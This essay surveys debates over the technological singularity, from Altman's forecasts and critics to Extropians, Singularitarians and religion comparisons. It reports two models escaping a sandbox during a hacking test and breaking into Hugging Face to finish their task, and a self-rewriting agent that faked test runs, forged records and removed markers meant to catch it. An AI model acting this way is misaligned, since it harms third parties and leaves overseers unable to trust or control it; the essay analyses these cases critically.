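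In the 1998 debate collected as *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, one contributor imagined a different kind of unnoticed crossing. A small part of humanity would go "beyond view", and most people would barely notice because they had stayed outside. Something similar could happen with AI companies. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the labs could take far longer to change daily life. An ordinary day is therefore consistent with everyone, a few people or nobody having crossed.

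### "The Gentle Singularity"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then listed what had not changed: robots were not walking the streets, people still died of disease, and most people did not talk to AI all day. He expected the 2030s to be wildly different from any earlier time in some ways, but not in the most important ones, because people would still love their families and "swim in lakes".

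*Past the event horizon* (Kahn, 2025) explained that "takeoff" usually means the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Altman made the weaker claim that researchers were using AI to help build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

The essay's title and tone depend on the idea that people can cross a horizon without noticing. Altman implied that the crossing was irreversible but did not argue the point. He came closest when he described self-reinforcing loops, in which AI earns money that pays for more data centres and robots may one day build more robots. Stopping such loops would be expensive but possible, unlike returning from beyond a black hole's horizon.

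Altman dropped the idea that nobody can see past the horizon, since he went on to forecast what lay beyond it. He was less confident a month later on Theo Von's podcast, where he said "No one knows what happens next" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity as 'this weird emergent thing'*).

Altman also wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and that it is "one smooth curve". Kevin Kelly had made the same observation in 2006 to argue that the singularity is always near and never arrives. Altman used it to reassure his readers that living through the change would feel "impressive but manageable". But no point on a smooth curve marks a horizon unless someone chooses a threshold, as Kurzweil did, and Altman didn't name one.

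Kelly has since written that the singularity originally meant a phase transition, a change of kind like water freezing, and that people, himself included, had confused it with an intelligence explosion. He thinks such a transition could come "any day now", long before an explosion. Altman's claim that the event horizon has been crossed would make more sense if it referred to a phase transition, but then he would have to say what changed in kind.

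### How the essay's forecasts turned out

Altman's essay contains three statements tied to particular years.

| Year | What Altman wrote | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Agents that do "real cognitive work" had arrived, and programming would never be the same | Correct |
| 2026 | Systems that can "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive | Correct, by a wide margin |
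| 2027 | Robots that do tasks in the real world may arrive | Not yet due |

The statement about 2025 mostly described what was already happening, because the year was almost half over. Agents have since taken over much of programming, but they have not replaced whole jobs as smoothly as some employers hoped. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points to companies that boasted of cutting staff with AI and then quietly hired people again.

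Altman made a real forecast for 2026, and it came true. AI systems proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, and settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. But his wording was loose enough that much smaller discoveries would have satisfied it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, noted at the time in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that whether the forecasts were bold depended on what counted as a novel insight or a real-world task. The forecast for 2027 is weaker still, because it is hedged with "may" and robots have worked in factories for decades.

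Altman also wrote that scientists were already saying AI had made them two or three times as productive. Robin Hanson asked whether their wages had doubled or tripled too. Mowshowitz put the question to an AI model, which answered that pay lags years behind output. That is reasonable, but the claim still depends on scientists' reports about themselves.

A correct forecast for the year after a supposed crossing is slight evidence against the idea that nobody can see past the event horizon, but not against Vinge's view, since he expected forecasts to fail only after superhuman minds appeared.

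### Calm before the storm

Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing his views and then objected to most of them. He wrote that if the takeoff had started, the quiet was the "calm before the storm", because building a superintelligence would make the world look strange, but being close to building one would not. He was also unimpressed by the promise that people would still love their families and swim in lakes, since people did those things in 1000 BCE and the promise means only that people will be alive.

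Mowshowitz objected most strongly to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He argued that people can't adapt to some things, such as decapitation, and that competing with something far more capable than they are is another. Altman expected people to find new work, as they did after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz replied that earlier machines were tools, which left people as the most capable agents, and that a superintelligence would do the new jobs better too.

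Altman expected people and machines to merge slowly. Mowshowitz compared this to chess, where people first beat computers and then lost to them. For a brief period, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but eventually the person no longer added anything.

Altman's safety plan was to first solve the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems act on what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz complained that Altman named the problem without suggesting how to solve it. He also thought the two stages conflict. If every system acts on what humanity collectively wants, it is unclear how much freedom each user has to direct one.

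The best reply on Altman's behalf is that slow change gives people time to find and correct mistakes. Mowshowitz partly supports this, since he attributes much of the calm to people not yet using what AI can already do. As long as habits and institutions change more slowly than the technology, they act as a brake. The writer Mark Pesce (2026) also expected a long run-up to the singularity, and Vinge called him a "Gradualist" for it. Since June 2025, AI has made discoveries that would have astonished most researchers, while daily life has stayed recognisable.

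This is a good argument for a gentle lead-up to the singularity. It also applies to what comes afterward, as long as people can still fix each mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that people could fix a mistake made in building a system strong enough to take over, and Altman doesn't answer them in his essay.

His metaphor doesn't support his argument either. A traveller can cross the horizon of a large black hole without noticing, but tidal forces tear her apart shortly before she reaches the singularity. A quiet year after the supposed crossing is therefore no evidence that later years will be quiet. It is no evidence of disaster either, because the year would be just as quiet if nobody had crossed anything.

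### "In the singularity", July 2026

On 25 July 2026 the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity". According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he called it the moment that he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table", though they hadn't done so very seriously. He expected it to be "hugely positive".

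Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to an X post about recent advances, including a breach that OpenAI had disclosed days earlier. According to OpenAI, two of its models escaped from a sealed environment during an internal test of their hacking skills and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because it might have what they needed to complete the test.

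Musk had been making this claim all year. In January he said that "we have entered the Singularity", and in early February he called a new social network for AI agents the beginning of it (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to*). He is not a reliable guide to such dates. In 2024 he predicted human-level AI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't come (Electrek, 2026). His statements about the singularity are consistent with each other, though, since something that began in January could still be going on in July.

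Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, gave the main objection in Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He accepted that escaping the sandbox would be part of a singularity, but he said the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". The models were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

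Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney added that the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) blamed the breach on poor security at OpenAI. Marcus likewise noted that a person had launched the test and that a physical firewall would have contained it.

These objections show that the breach was not the start of a singularity, but Jackson's requirement that an AI choose its own goals is too strict. Good's ultraintelligent machine could be perfectly docile and still set off an intelligence explosion. An AI can also do harm while pursuing a goal that people chose, as the two models did when they broke into another company to score well on their assigned task. The point about shutting the models down is more important because it bears directly on whether anyone has passed a point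 of no return.

### "On the eve", December 2026

On 6 December 2026 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released a podcast in which Altman agreed with "the SF crowd" that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He said the next models would be able to invent things nobody could have invented before. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* that Altman thought the order of the inventions would probably be very unpredictable, "but the trend seems certain".

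By using the word "eve", Altman placed the singularity in the future, less than five months after he had placed it in the present. Whether his three statements can all be true depends on what he meant by "singularity".

| If the singularity is | "Past the event horizon", June 2025 | "In the singularity", July 2026 | "On the eve", December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A period in which AI speeds up AI research | True | True | False, because it has begun |
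| The arrival of superintelligence, or of AI that improves itself without people | Possibly true | False | Possibly true |
| The date after which nobody can forecast | False, because Altman forecast 2026 correctly | Probably false | Possibly true |
| A gradual change with no definite start | True in a loose sense | True in a loose sense | True in a loose sense |

The first and last statements fit together well, because a traveller passes the event horizon before she reaches the singularity. On that reading, Altman thought in 2025 that superintelligence had become unavoidable, and in December 2026 that it was close.

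The July statement doesn't fit, because if Altman was in the singularity in July and out of it by December, it would hardly be a point of no return. The gradual definition fits all three statements, but only because it fits almost any statement. Pesce calls the present "peri-singular", meaning somewhere on a gradient, which gives no way to identify the eve of the singularity.

Altman was probably using the word in two senses. In July, when he also said "like", he seems to have meant the exciting period he had imagined at lunch. In December he meant a time that has not come yet, when "we push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and he was not very confident that it would go well for people.

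Altman's own view of the future had also shortened. In 2025 he speculated about discoveries up to 2035. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported that in December 2026 he said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. We would expect this near a prediction horizon if it had stopped receding, as Vinge's strongest remarks require. However, one executive's loss of confidence is weak evidence, and in the same interview he still predicted that people would stop catching colds.

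### Looking for a horizon from inside

The position of an event horizon depends on the future, so physicists who simulate colliding black holes can find it only after the simulation ends, by tracing light rays backwards from the final state. While the simulation runs, they look instead for a closed surface where even light aimed outwards is pulled inwards. Under fairly mild assumptions, relativity implies that such a surface lies inside an event horizon.

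A historical point of no return also depends on what happens later. If every country agreed in 2028 to stop building more powerful AI and kept to the agreement, it would follow that nobody had passed a point of no return on the way to superintelligence in June 2025. Altman's essay was therefore partly a forecast about decisions that other people had not yet made, and his later support for limits on AI makes sense only if some of those decisions are still open.

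The complete future of a spacetime determines where a black hole's event horizon lies, but knowing how history turned out isn't enough to show when an outcome became inevitable. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, people might still have had a chance to prevent it in 2025 and not taken it.

People would therefore need something they can observe now that implies there is no way back, as the closed surface does for physicists. What to look for depends on what they think has become irreversible.

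If crossing the event horizon means that the knowledge of how to build today's AI can no longer be withdrawn, the evidence is easy to find. Researchers have published the main methods, and nobody can recall a model from the thousands of computers that hold copies of it. But this was already true well before June 2025, and it is also true of older technologies such as printing.

If crossing the event horizon means that superintelligence is now unavoidable, the evidence would be a series of serious attempts to stop its development, all of which failed for a reason that would defeat later attempts too. Vinge suggested such a reason in 1993, when he argued that competition would defeat any ban. Nobody has tried a worldwide halt, so his argument remains untested.

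If the claim is that people have lost control of AI systems, the evidence would be a system that people tried and failed to shut down. In July, OpenAI succeeded in shutting down two models. This is good evidence that people could control those two models, but much weaker evidence that they would be able to control a future system that could copy itself elsewhere or hide its abilities until nobody could stop it.

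Marcus goes further and says that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and that greed is the main thing stopping them. He is right that the machines can be shut off, but a point of no return can also depend on what people are willing to do. If greed kept every company from ever stopping, the outcome would be the same as if the machines couldn't be shut off. Predicting whether that will happen requires more knowledge of governments and markets than of AI.

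Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, found "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control". Axios reported that the people who build the most advanced AI increasingly believe the event horizon "is already behind us". Szczerba's statement is easier to defend because it describes the available evidence, while their claim can be true only if nobody stops AI development later.

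### Three tests for the singularity itself

Most definitions of the singularity describe something observable, so checking whether it has begun is easier than checking whether anyone has passed a point of no return. Sanders notes that nobody has agreed on a threshold, but the earlier writers provide several.

How often people announce the singularity doesn't show whether it has arrived. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a light-hearted blog post, Pedersen fitted several measures of AI progress to a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date, and got a date in 2034. One measure had only two data points, so a curve of this kind was bound to fit it perfectly. The only measure that really followed the curve was the number of research papers about "emergence", the appearance of unexpected abilities in AI. Pedersen concluded that human attention to AI was accelerating, rather than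 AI itself.

Vinge's test has two parts. The first requires minds that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension, and no AI system in late 2026 does. Riemer and Peter object to any such comparison because there is "no single ladder" that people and machines both climb. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. This is a sound objection to ranking minds by a single number, but Vinge's definition doesn't require such a ranking, since a machine that beat people at every task would surpass them however the tasks were weighted.

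The second part is the size of the change. Vinge expected one "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", and early humans changed the world far faster than other animals could. In mathematics, a few cases now look like a similar jump in speed. An AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run, after people had failed to prove it for seventeen years. That is about two thousand times faster, but the ratio overstates the difference because few people worked on the problem full time and the proof built on what they had found. Similar cases are hard to find outside mathematics and software, and the world economy still grows by roughly 3 percent a year.

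Kurzweil's test for the singularity is a merger of people and machines, which he dates to 2045. Hardly anyone has a brain implant, and nobody has one that makes them more intelligent, so by this test the singularity has not begun. Kurzweil conceded in 2006 that the singularity is not a discrete event, although Quiroz-Gutierrez calls his version "an unmistakable break", in contrast to Altman's gradual change. Kurzweil's smooth curve is much like Altman's, and the two men differ mainly about how far along the curve people are.

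Good's test requires a machine to surpass every human at every intellectual activity and therefore be able to design a better machine. To assess the first part, Marcus used ten tasks from a bet about whether AI could match the best humans. In the summer of 2026, he counted at most two that AI could do. He counted before that autumn's mathematical results, so the number may now be too low, but AI would have to do all ten to meet Good's definition.

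The second half is closer. In 2025 a team from the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own program. As Kahn describes it, the system studies records of how it did on a programming test, proposes one change to its code, makes it and takes the test again. It stores every version that works, including ones that score worse than the versions they came from, so that it can return to them and try other changes. After 80 generations its score on one test had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On another it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, while the best human-written agent scored 16 percent.

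But the system improved the program around a language model, not the model itself. It was more like an engineer who makes better tools than one who becomes more intelligent. Riemer and Peter make a similar point about all current systems, whose parameters are fixed once training ends. That alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because Good's machine designs successors and need not change itself. Whether one occurs depends on how much of the work of designing and training the next model still requires people.

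In August 2026 AI development still depended a good deal on people. According to Axios, they chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the enormous computing systems used for training, though Anthropic expected its model Claude to be able to automate nearly all AI research soon. Bostrom saw only "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He thought AI could not keep learning on the job, and compared today's systems to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day".

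Good also required the machine to be docile enough to explain how to control it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse on this condition. It sometimes claimed to have run tests that it hadn't, and forged the records. The researchers then rewarded it for doing this less often. In many cases it improved, but in others it removed the markers they were using to catch it. They found out because they kept a complete record of its changes that it couldn't alter.

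## Movements built on the word, and the charge of religion

Small groups of enthusiasts organised to bring about the singularity long before any executive announced that it had begun. Critics soon compared them to religious believers, and the enthusiasts worked hard to argue against the comparison.

### The Extropians

Much of the early argument about Vinge took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a 1990s movement led by Max More. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) defined "extropy" as a measure of intelligence, energy, vitality and other qualities he wanted to increase. His first principle was "Boundless Expansion", which included greater intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and "advancing without end" into the universe. Kurzweil later forecast much the same future, but More presented it as a goal, so evidence about computer prices could not count against it. More softened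 the wording in a later version, which renamed the principle "Perpetual Progress" and made the lifespan "indefinite".

The event horizon appears in the same document. More wrote that progress was leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to a singularity, when people "cannot accurately foresee life beyond that horizon". The two pictures are easier to combine in a programme than in a forecast, because people can commit to settling a frontier without knowing what they will find there.

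The Observer (1995) described the Extropians' T-shirts, their greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake that ended with both people reaching upwards. Some members took new names, including More, whose surname had been O'Connor. In 2000 one member urged the others to reread an older version of the principles, which she found easy to remember "and to chant". Yudkowsky replied to her message.

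Max More rejected religious dogma. He wrote that faith in a better future means relying on an outside force, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials, and that it makes people passive. By this test, someone who waits for a superintelligence to solve the world's problems has faith, but someone with the same beliefs about what it will do who tries to build one does not.

### Partisans of the singularity

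Yudkowsky intended to build a movement around the Singularity. In December 1996 he answered a charge of "Singularity-worship" on the Extropians' mailing list. He conceded that his statements had sounded like pure faith, but said he had based his claim that superhuman minds would be ethical on a long analysis of how minds pursue goals. He ended by asking whether that was now "sufficiently atheist".

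An Extropian called Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian", and according to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky asked him for "ownership of the word" and got it. Under the earlier definition, a Singularitarian only had to advocate the idea that technology would cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) required Singularitarians to want greater-than-human intelligence and to work towards it, and called them "the partisans of the Singularity".

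Yudkowsky wrote two of the rules for Singularitarians partly to protect the idea from people who might distort it. One defined the singularity as a "natural, non-mystical" event, which people would cause by pressing buttons, not by chanting spells. Members who thought it would trigger Armageddon could stay if they kept fairly quiet about it, but those who wanted Armageddon for its own sake should call themselves "Armageddonists". The other required a Singularitarian to share whatever fate awaited most of humanity, which excluded anyone who hoped to become a god and leave everyone else behind.

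Yudkowsky called the best outcome "Apotheosis", meaning endless growth for every human being, "life without bound, without end". He wanted to abolish pain, poverty, tyranny and death, and noted that 150,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, if a singularity would have saved them. All four of his grandparents were still alive, and he wanted to keep them alive. He wrote, however, that Apotheosis could "never be a promise".

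His second reason to hurry was that he thought somebody would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He opposed banning dangerous technologies, even nanotechnology, which he expected to cause a short worldwide war, because he thought a ban would leave development to rogue states and terrorists.

The same document treats Vinge's event horizon as "the final heart of the Singularity". Yudkowsky combined it with his hopes by trusting intelligence. He argued that earlier minds had misunderstood the most important questions, so people today probably do too, and a greater mind would have a better chance of getting them right. This trust was the closest his cause came to faith, and he later gave up the assumption behind it. By the 2001 revision he was already less sure, writing that things had become "a bit more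 complicated".

He also thought that people's beliefs about what lay beyond the singularity should have little effect on what they did. That is reasonable if every likely outcome is good, but if some outcomes are fatal and people can change the odds, those beliefs matter more than anything else in the plan.

Yudkowsky insisted that Singularitarians had no leader. In September 2000 a member of the Extropians' list suggested, with a winking emoticon, that Singularitarians call themselves "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap, wrote "This is not a cult!" and said that he had no authority over anyone.

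### An institute gives up its name

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He had already described a route to the singularity in *The Plan to Singularity* and intended to spend his life carrying it out. From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference that brought the idea to a wider audience.

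Kurzweil used the movement's name more loosely. For him, a singularitarian was someone who understood the singularity and had thought about what it meant for their own life, even if they had not joined or built anything. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* mentions a chapter of his 2005 book titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian".

Kurzweil's own institution, Singularity University, aimed at people with influence. It opened in 2009 at a NASA research park in California, with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. Geraci (2010) reported in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first nine-week graduate programme. The university also ran ten-day courses for executives. Peter Diamandis, who led it with Kurzweil, promised them a "forward looking radar" for the technologies that would change their companies over the next five to ten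 years. A company can use such a forecast without believing in either an event horizon or an endless expansion, so "singularity" had begun to mean little more than fast technological change.

Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute in December 2012. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and admitted that the name didn't explain what the institute did. Its market research suggested that this was an advantage. Researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", a word Yudkowsky had used in 2000 to define Singularitarians.

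The institute had also handed its courses on rational thinking to a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and wanted to concentrate on technical research. When its new website opened in February 2013, MIRI described this as a shift away from "movement-building".

The agreement with Singularity University is enough to explain the renaming. People sometimes explain it as an attempt to escape the singularity's religious reputation, but the announcement doesn't mention religion. Still, the worry about sounding partisan suggests that the old name had become a burden among researchers. A reader commenting on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute* welcomed the change because the word had "pretty much lost its meaning".

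The mission stayed the same, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", but Yudkowsky reversed his view of how to achieve it. In 2000 he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and by 2025 he was arguing that nobody should build it.

### Salvation by technology

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed case that the singularity is a religious idea. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The table lists the parallels he drew in *Apocalyptic AI* and in his 2010 article.

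| | Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit minds and then kill them |
| What will end it | God will soon defeat evil | Technology will soon free minds from those limits |
| What people become | Beings with glorified bodies | Minds that run as software |
| What happens to the dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them so closely that they count as the same people |
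| Where everyone lives | A kingdom without evil | Cyberspace, and eventually a universe that thinks |
| Why it is certain | God has planned it | Evolution and technology follow laws |

The comparison fits Moravec better than Kurzweil, who writes more about adding machines to living brains than about leaving the body behind. It also leaves out the idea of a mind that nobody can understand, which appears in Vinge's 1993 essay. He closed the essay by agreeing with the physicist Freeman Dyson that God is a mind that has "passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". Earlier in the essay, he imagined a universe full of "benevolent gods" who served people, and said he might wish to become one.

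Kurzweil invites the comparison to religion even more openly. According to Geraci, Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. In the last of Kurzweil's six epochs, intelligence spreads through the cosmos. He called this "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". The New Republic described him as the leading spokesman for "AI messianism".

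Unlike the God of the Bible, Vinge's and Kurzweil's gods come at the end of history instead of creating the world. Some theologians think the resemblance is superficial for other reasons. Geraci and Robinson note that Noreen Herzfeld, who studies religion and computing, found that the technological promises conflict with most of what Christianity means by transcendence.

Geraci also made the stronger claim that widespread Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world caused these ideas. A resemblance is weak evidence for that, since people in every culture have wanted to escape death. His comparison with Japan supports the claim somewhat. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them, and popular Japanese books connected robots with Buddhism and Shinto rather than with a coming end of the world. But Japan differs from the United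 States in many other ways, and Geraci said the subject needed much more research.

Geraci's evidence of the ideas' influence was mixed as well. Of the robotics enthusiasts he surveyed, 30 percent had read at least one of the books. But many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Geraci accepted that robotics research doesn't depend on such promises. He thought they mattered more for what the public expects and what governments pay for. For example, a 2007 report by a US congressional committee discussed the singularity as a reason to take nanotechnology seriously.

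The historian Michael Bess compared Kurzweil with the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin, who both believed that history has a built-in goal. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess argued that nobody can verify or refute such a story, because that would require seeing the whole of history from outside. He also found Kurzweil's story "missing a sense of the tragic", given how close the Cuban missile crisis came to nuclear war. Bess is right that nobody can test a claim about cosmic destiny, though anyone can check Kurzweil's forecasts of computer prices.

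### "The Rapture for nerds"

The best-known version of the charge comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), in which, according to the SF Encyclopedia, a character describes the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds". The Rapture is an event in which some Protestants believe Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven, leaving everyone else on Earth. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow* credits MacLeod with the first use of the phrase and calls it "clearly dismissive and ironic". Stross and Doctorow later adapted it for the title of their comic novel.

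The joke works because both stories offer a sudden escape from death. It fits Yudkowsky's principles less well, because he had ruled out a singularity that saved only believers. He thought the forces involved would be far too powerful for ideological differences between people to matter.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, made a more serious accusation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism and longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind much of the effort to build human-level AI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that its racism, ableism and other prejudices survive among the people building AI, and that these people use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid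 accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because it is possible to design safety tests for them.

Their main charge is therefore about eugenics, though Torres has also made the charge of religion. An article listed on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page run by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, calls longtermism a "disturbing secular religion".

The connection with eugenics has some basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was soon afterwards president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Yudkowsky saw a related danger in 2000, when he worried that people who wanted a singularity only for themselves might take over his movement and that outsiders would then be right to call its members Nazis. But an idea's origins don't show what its present supporters believe, and evidence that AI companies discriminate or avoid accountability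 has to come from what they do now.

The acronym also groups Kurzweil, who welcomes superintelligence, with Yudkowsky, who wants to prevent it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It may help a historian trace who influenced whom, but a reader can't use it to predict whether a given person wants to speed AI up or stop it.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar criticism of Gebru and Torres, tracing their rhetoric to theological and political debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. This reply has the same weakness as the argument it answers, because the critics could have borrowed their language from theologians and still be right.

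### Can a resemblance show that a claim is false?

Yudkowsky complained about the religious label in 2007. After setting out his three schools, he described a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the singularity, which he called "Apocalyptism". This was the impression of someone who had read a blog post about a newspaper article and concluded that some nerds expected something huge and unspecified to happen. Yudkowsky parodied that person's verdict as "It's geek religion, man," and objected that Apocalyptism contained none of the three schools' arguments.

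Yudkowsky's complaint is fair against people who use "religion" only as an insult, but it doesn't apply to Geraci, who gave an argument about where the ideas came from and why they spread. Geraci wrote that the promises deserve attention "whether or not they are plausible", so he and Yudkowsky could both be right.

The history of the Big Bang theory shows that a resemblance to religion doesn't make a claim false. Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the theory, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked it partly because it sounded like the biblical creation. Most cosmologists accepted the theory after radio astronomers detected faint radiation left over from the early universe.

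A resemblance to religion can still make people's belief weaker evidence. If a story promises an end to death, many people will want to believe it whether or not it is true, so the number of believers and their certainty count for less. The resemblance doesn't weaken an argument about chips or algorithms, which is just as good or bad whoever makes it.

Some critics also use the history of failed prophecies as evidence. Geraci's *Engineering Prophecies* remarks that prophetic books have a poor record of producing the apocalypse, and that the step from better email tools to godlike machines is larger than enthusiasts admit. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) extends the comparison to people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and cites a list of dates when people expected the world to end.

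Such a list is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date without explaining how they reached it. It is less relevant to forecasts based on a mechanism that others can check, which belong with other technological forecasts, whose record is mixed rather than hopeless. The step that Geraci described has also become smaller now that AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for years without success.

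Thelot's extension strains the comparison with religion. In Yudkowsky's current forecast, a superintelligence kills everyone, including the people who predicted it. Nobody reaches a heavenly new world or receives a better body, so the forecast lacks two of Geraci's three elements. It keeps only the belief that something terrible will happen soon, which people have also held about nuclear war for ordinary reasons.

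The religious reading is better at explaining why the idea attracts people. A cause that might end all suffering gives its members a purpose that few jobs offer. Yudkowsky wrote in his principles that because he was working to stop every evil, he could look any suffering person "squarely in the eye", which he called "a nice feeling". This helps explain why he devoted his life to the singularity at seventeen, and why people who joined him wrote about it fervently.

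It also helps explain the appeal of dates. Most readers could live to see a singularity in 2045, but not one in 2300. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, and he predicts that by the early 2030s medicine will be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. If he is right, anyone who survives the next few years has a chance of living indefinitely. Such hopes could make people reluctant to give up a date, and Kurzweil has kept 2045 while lowering the increase in intelligence he expects by then. But companies also lower their targets to meet a deadline, so this habit isn't unique to religion.

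Treating believers in the singularity as a single church can mislead people about what they think. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, assuming he was a disciple of Kurzweil, and the interview went badly. Horgan later called Yudkowsky "no one's follower" in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

Horgan was also among the sceptics in *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report on the singularity that year. According to Geraci, most contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all thought this was at least centuries away. Progress over the next eighteen years makes that estimate look far too long. The religious tone of Kurzweil's books was as obvious in 2008 as it is now, but it didn't help readers judge how fast AI would improve.

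## What each picture leads people to expect and to propose

People who picture the singularity as an event horizon, an open frontier or an intelligence explosion expect different things from it. The table lists the expectations and proposals that best fit each picture. Hardly anyone holds only one of these pictures, and Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky each combined at least two.

| | Event horizon | Open frontier | Intelligence explosion |
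|---|---|---|---|
| Can people forecast what follows? | No, or only its most general features | Yes: more intelligence, longer lives and the settlement of space | Partly: the most capable mind will get its way, but nobody can say how |
| Do human values carry over? | Nobody can tell | Yes, because people and machines grow together | Only if someone manages to build them in |
| Who benefits? | Nobody can tell | Eventually, everyone who takes part | Anyone whose interests the machine's goals include, which might be nobody |
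| Is there a last chance to act? | Yes, before the crossing | No, people can keep correcting their course | Yes, before the machine can resist correction |
| What should people do beforehand? | Set things up well, or stay away | Build quickly and share the results | Learn to control the machine, or don't build it |

The frontier picture supports forecasts of quantities, such as how much computing there will be or how long people will live. The intelligence explosion supports a forecast of who will have power. But people who hold either picture can say little more about what an ordinary day would be like than people who believe in the horizon.

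The disagreement about values is mostly about who becomes superhuman. Kurzweil expects people to do so and bring their values with them, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine with goals of its own. OpenAI's leaders described another possibility in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and dangerous, and that people's long-term role would include "deciding what is worth doing". In this version of the frontier, people direct machines far more capable than they are. Kurzweil thought people would have to merge with the machines to keep up, and Vinge doubted that unenhanced people could even follow what was happening.

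The same plan promises "a personal AGI" to everyone on Earth. It compares AI to electricity and notes that electricity's benefits reached people unevenly. According to Sanders, Altman said in December 2026 that AI would make society far richer even though GDP might fall. This is possible because GDP counts what people pay, so it can fall when a treatment becomes almost free. If he is right, economic statistics like those Nordhaus examined could miss much of the change.

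### Opposite advice from the same picture

People who share a picture often disagree about what to do. At seventeen, Yudkowsky concluded that discussing life after the singularity was futile because superhuman minds would be incomprehensible. Bostrom objected in 1998 that this view would leave people no reason to try to improve the outcome.

In 1993, Vinge thought competition made the singularity unavoidable, but he wrote that people had the "freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which something small can set off, and admitted that people might not know which nudge was right. Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to ban the development of superintelligence because they think nobody would survive a failed attempt.

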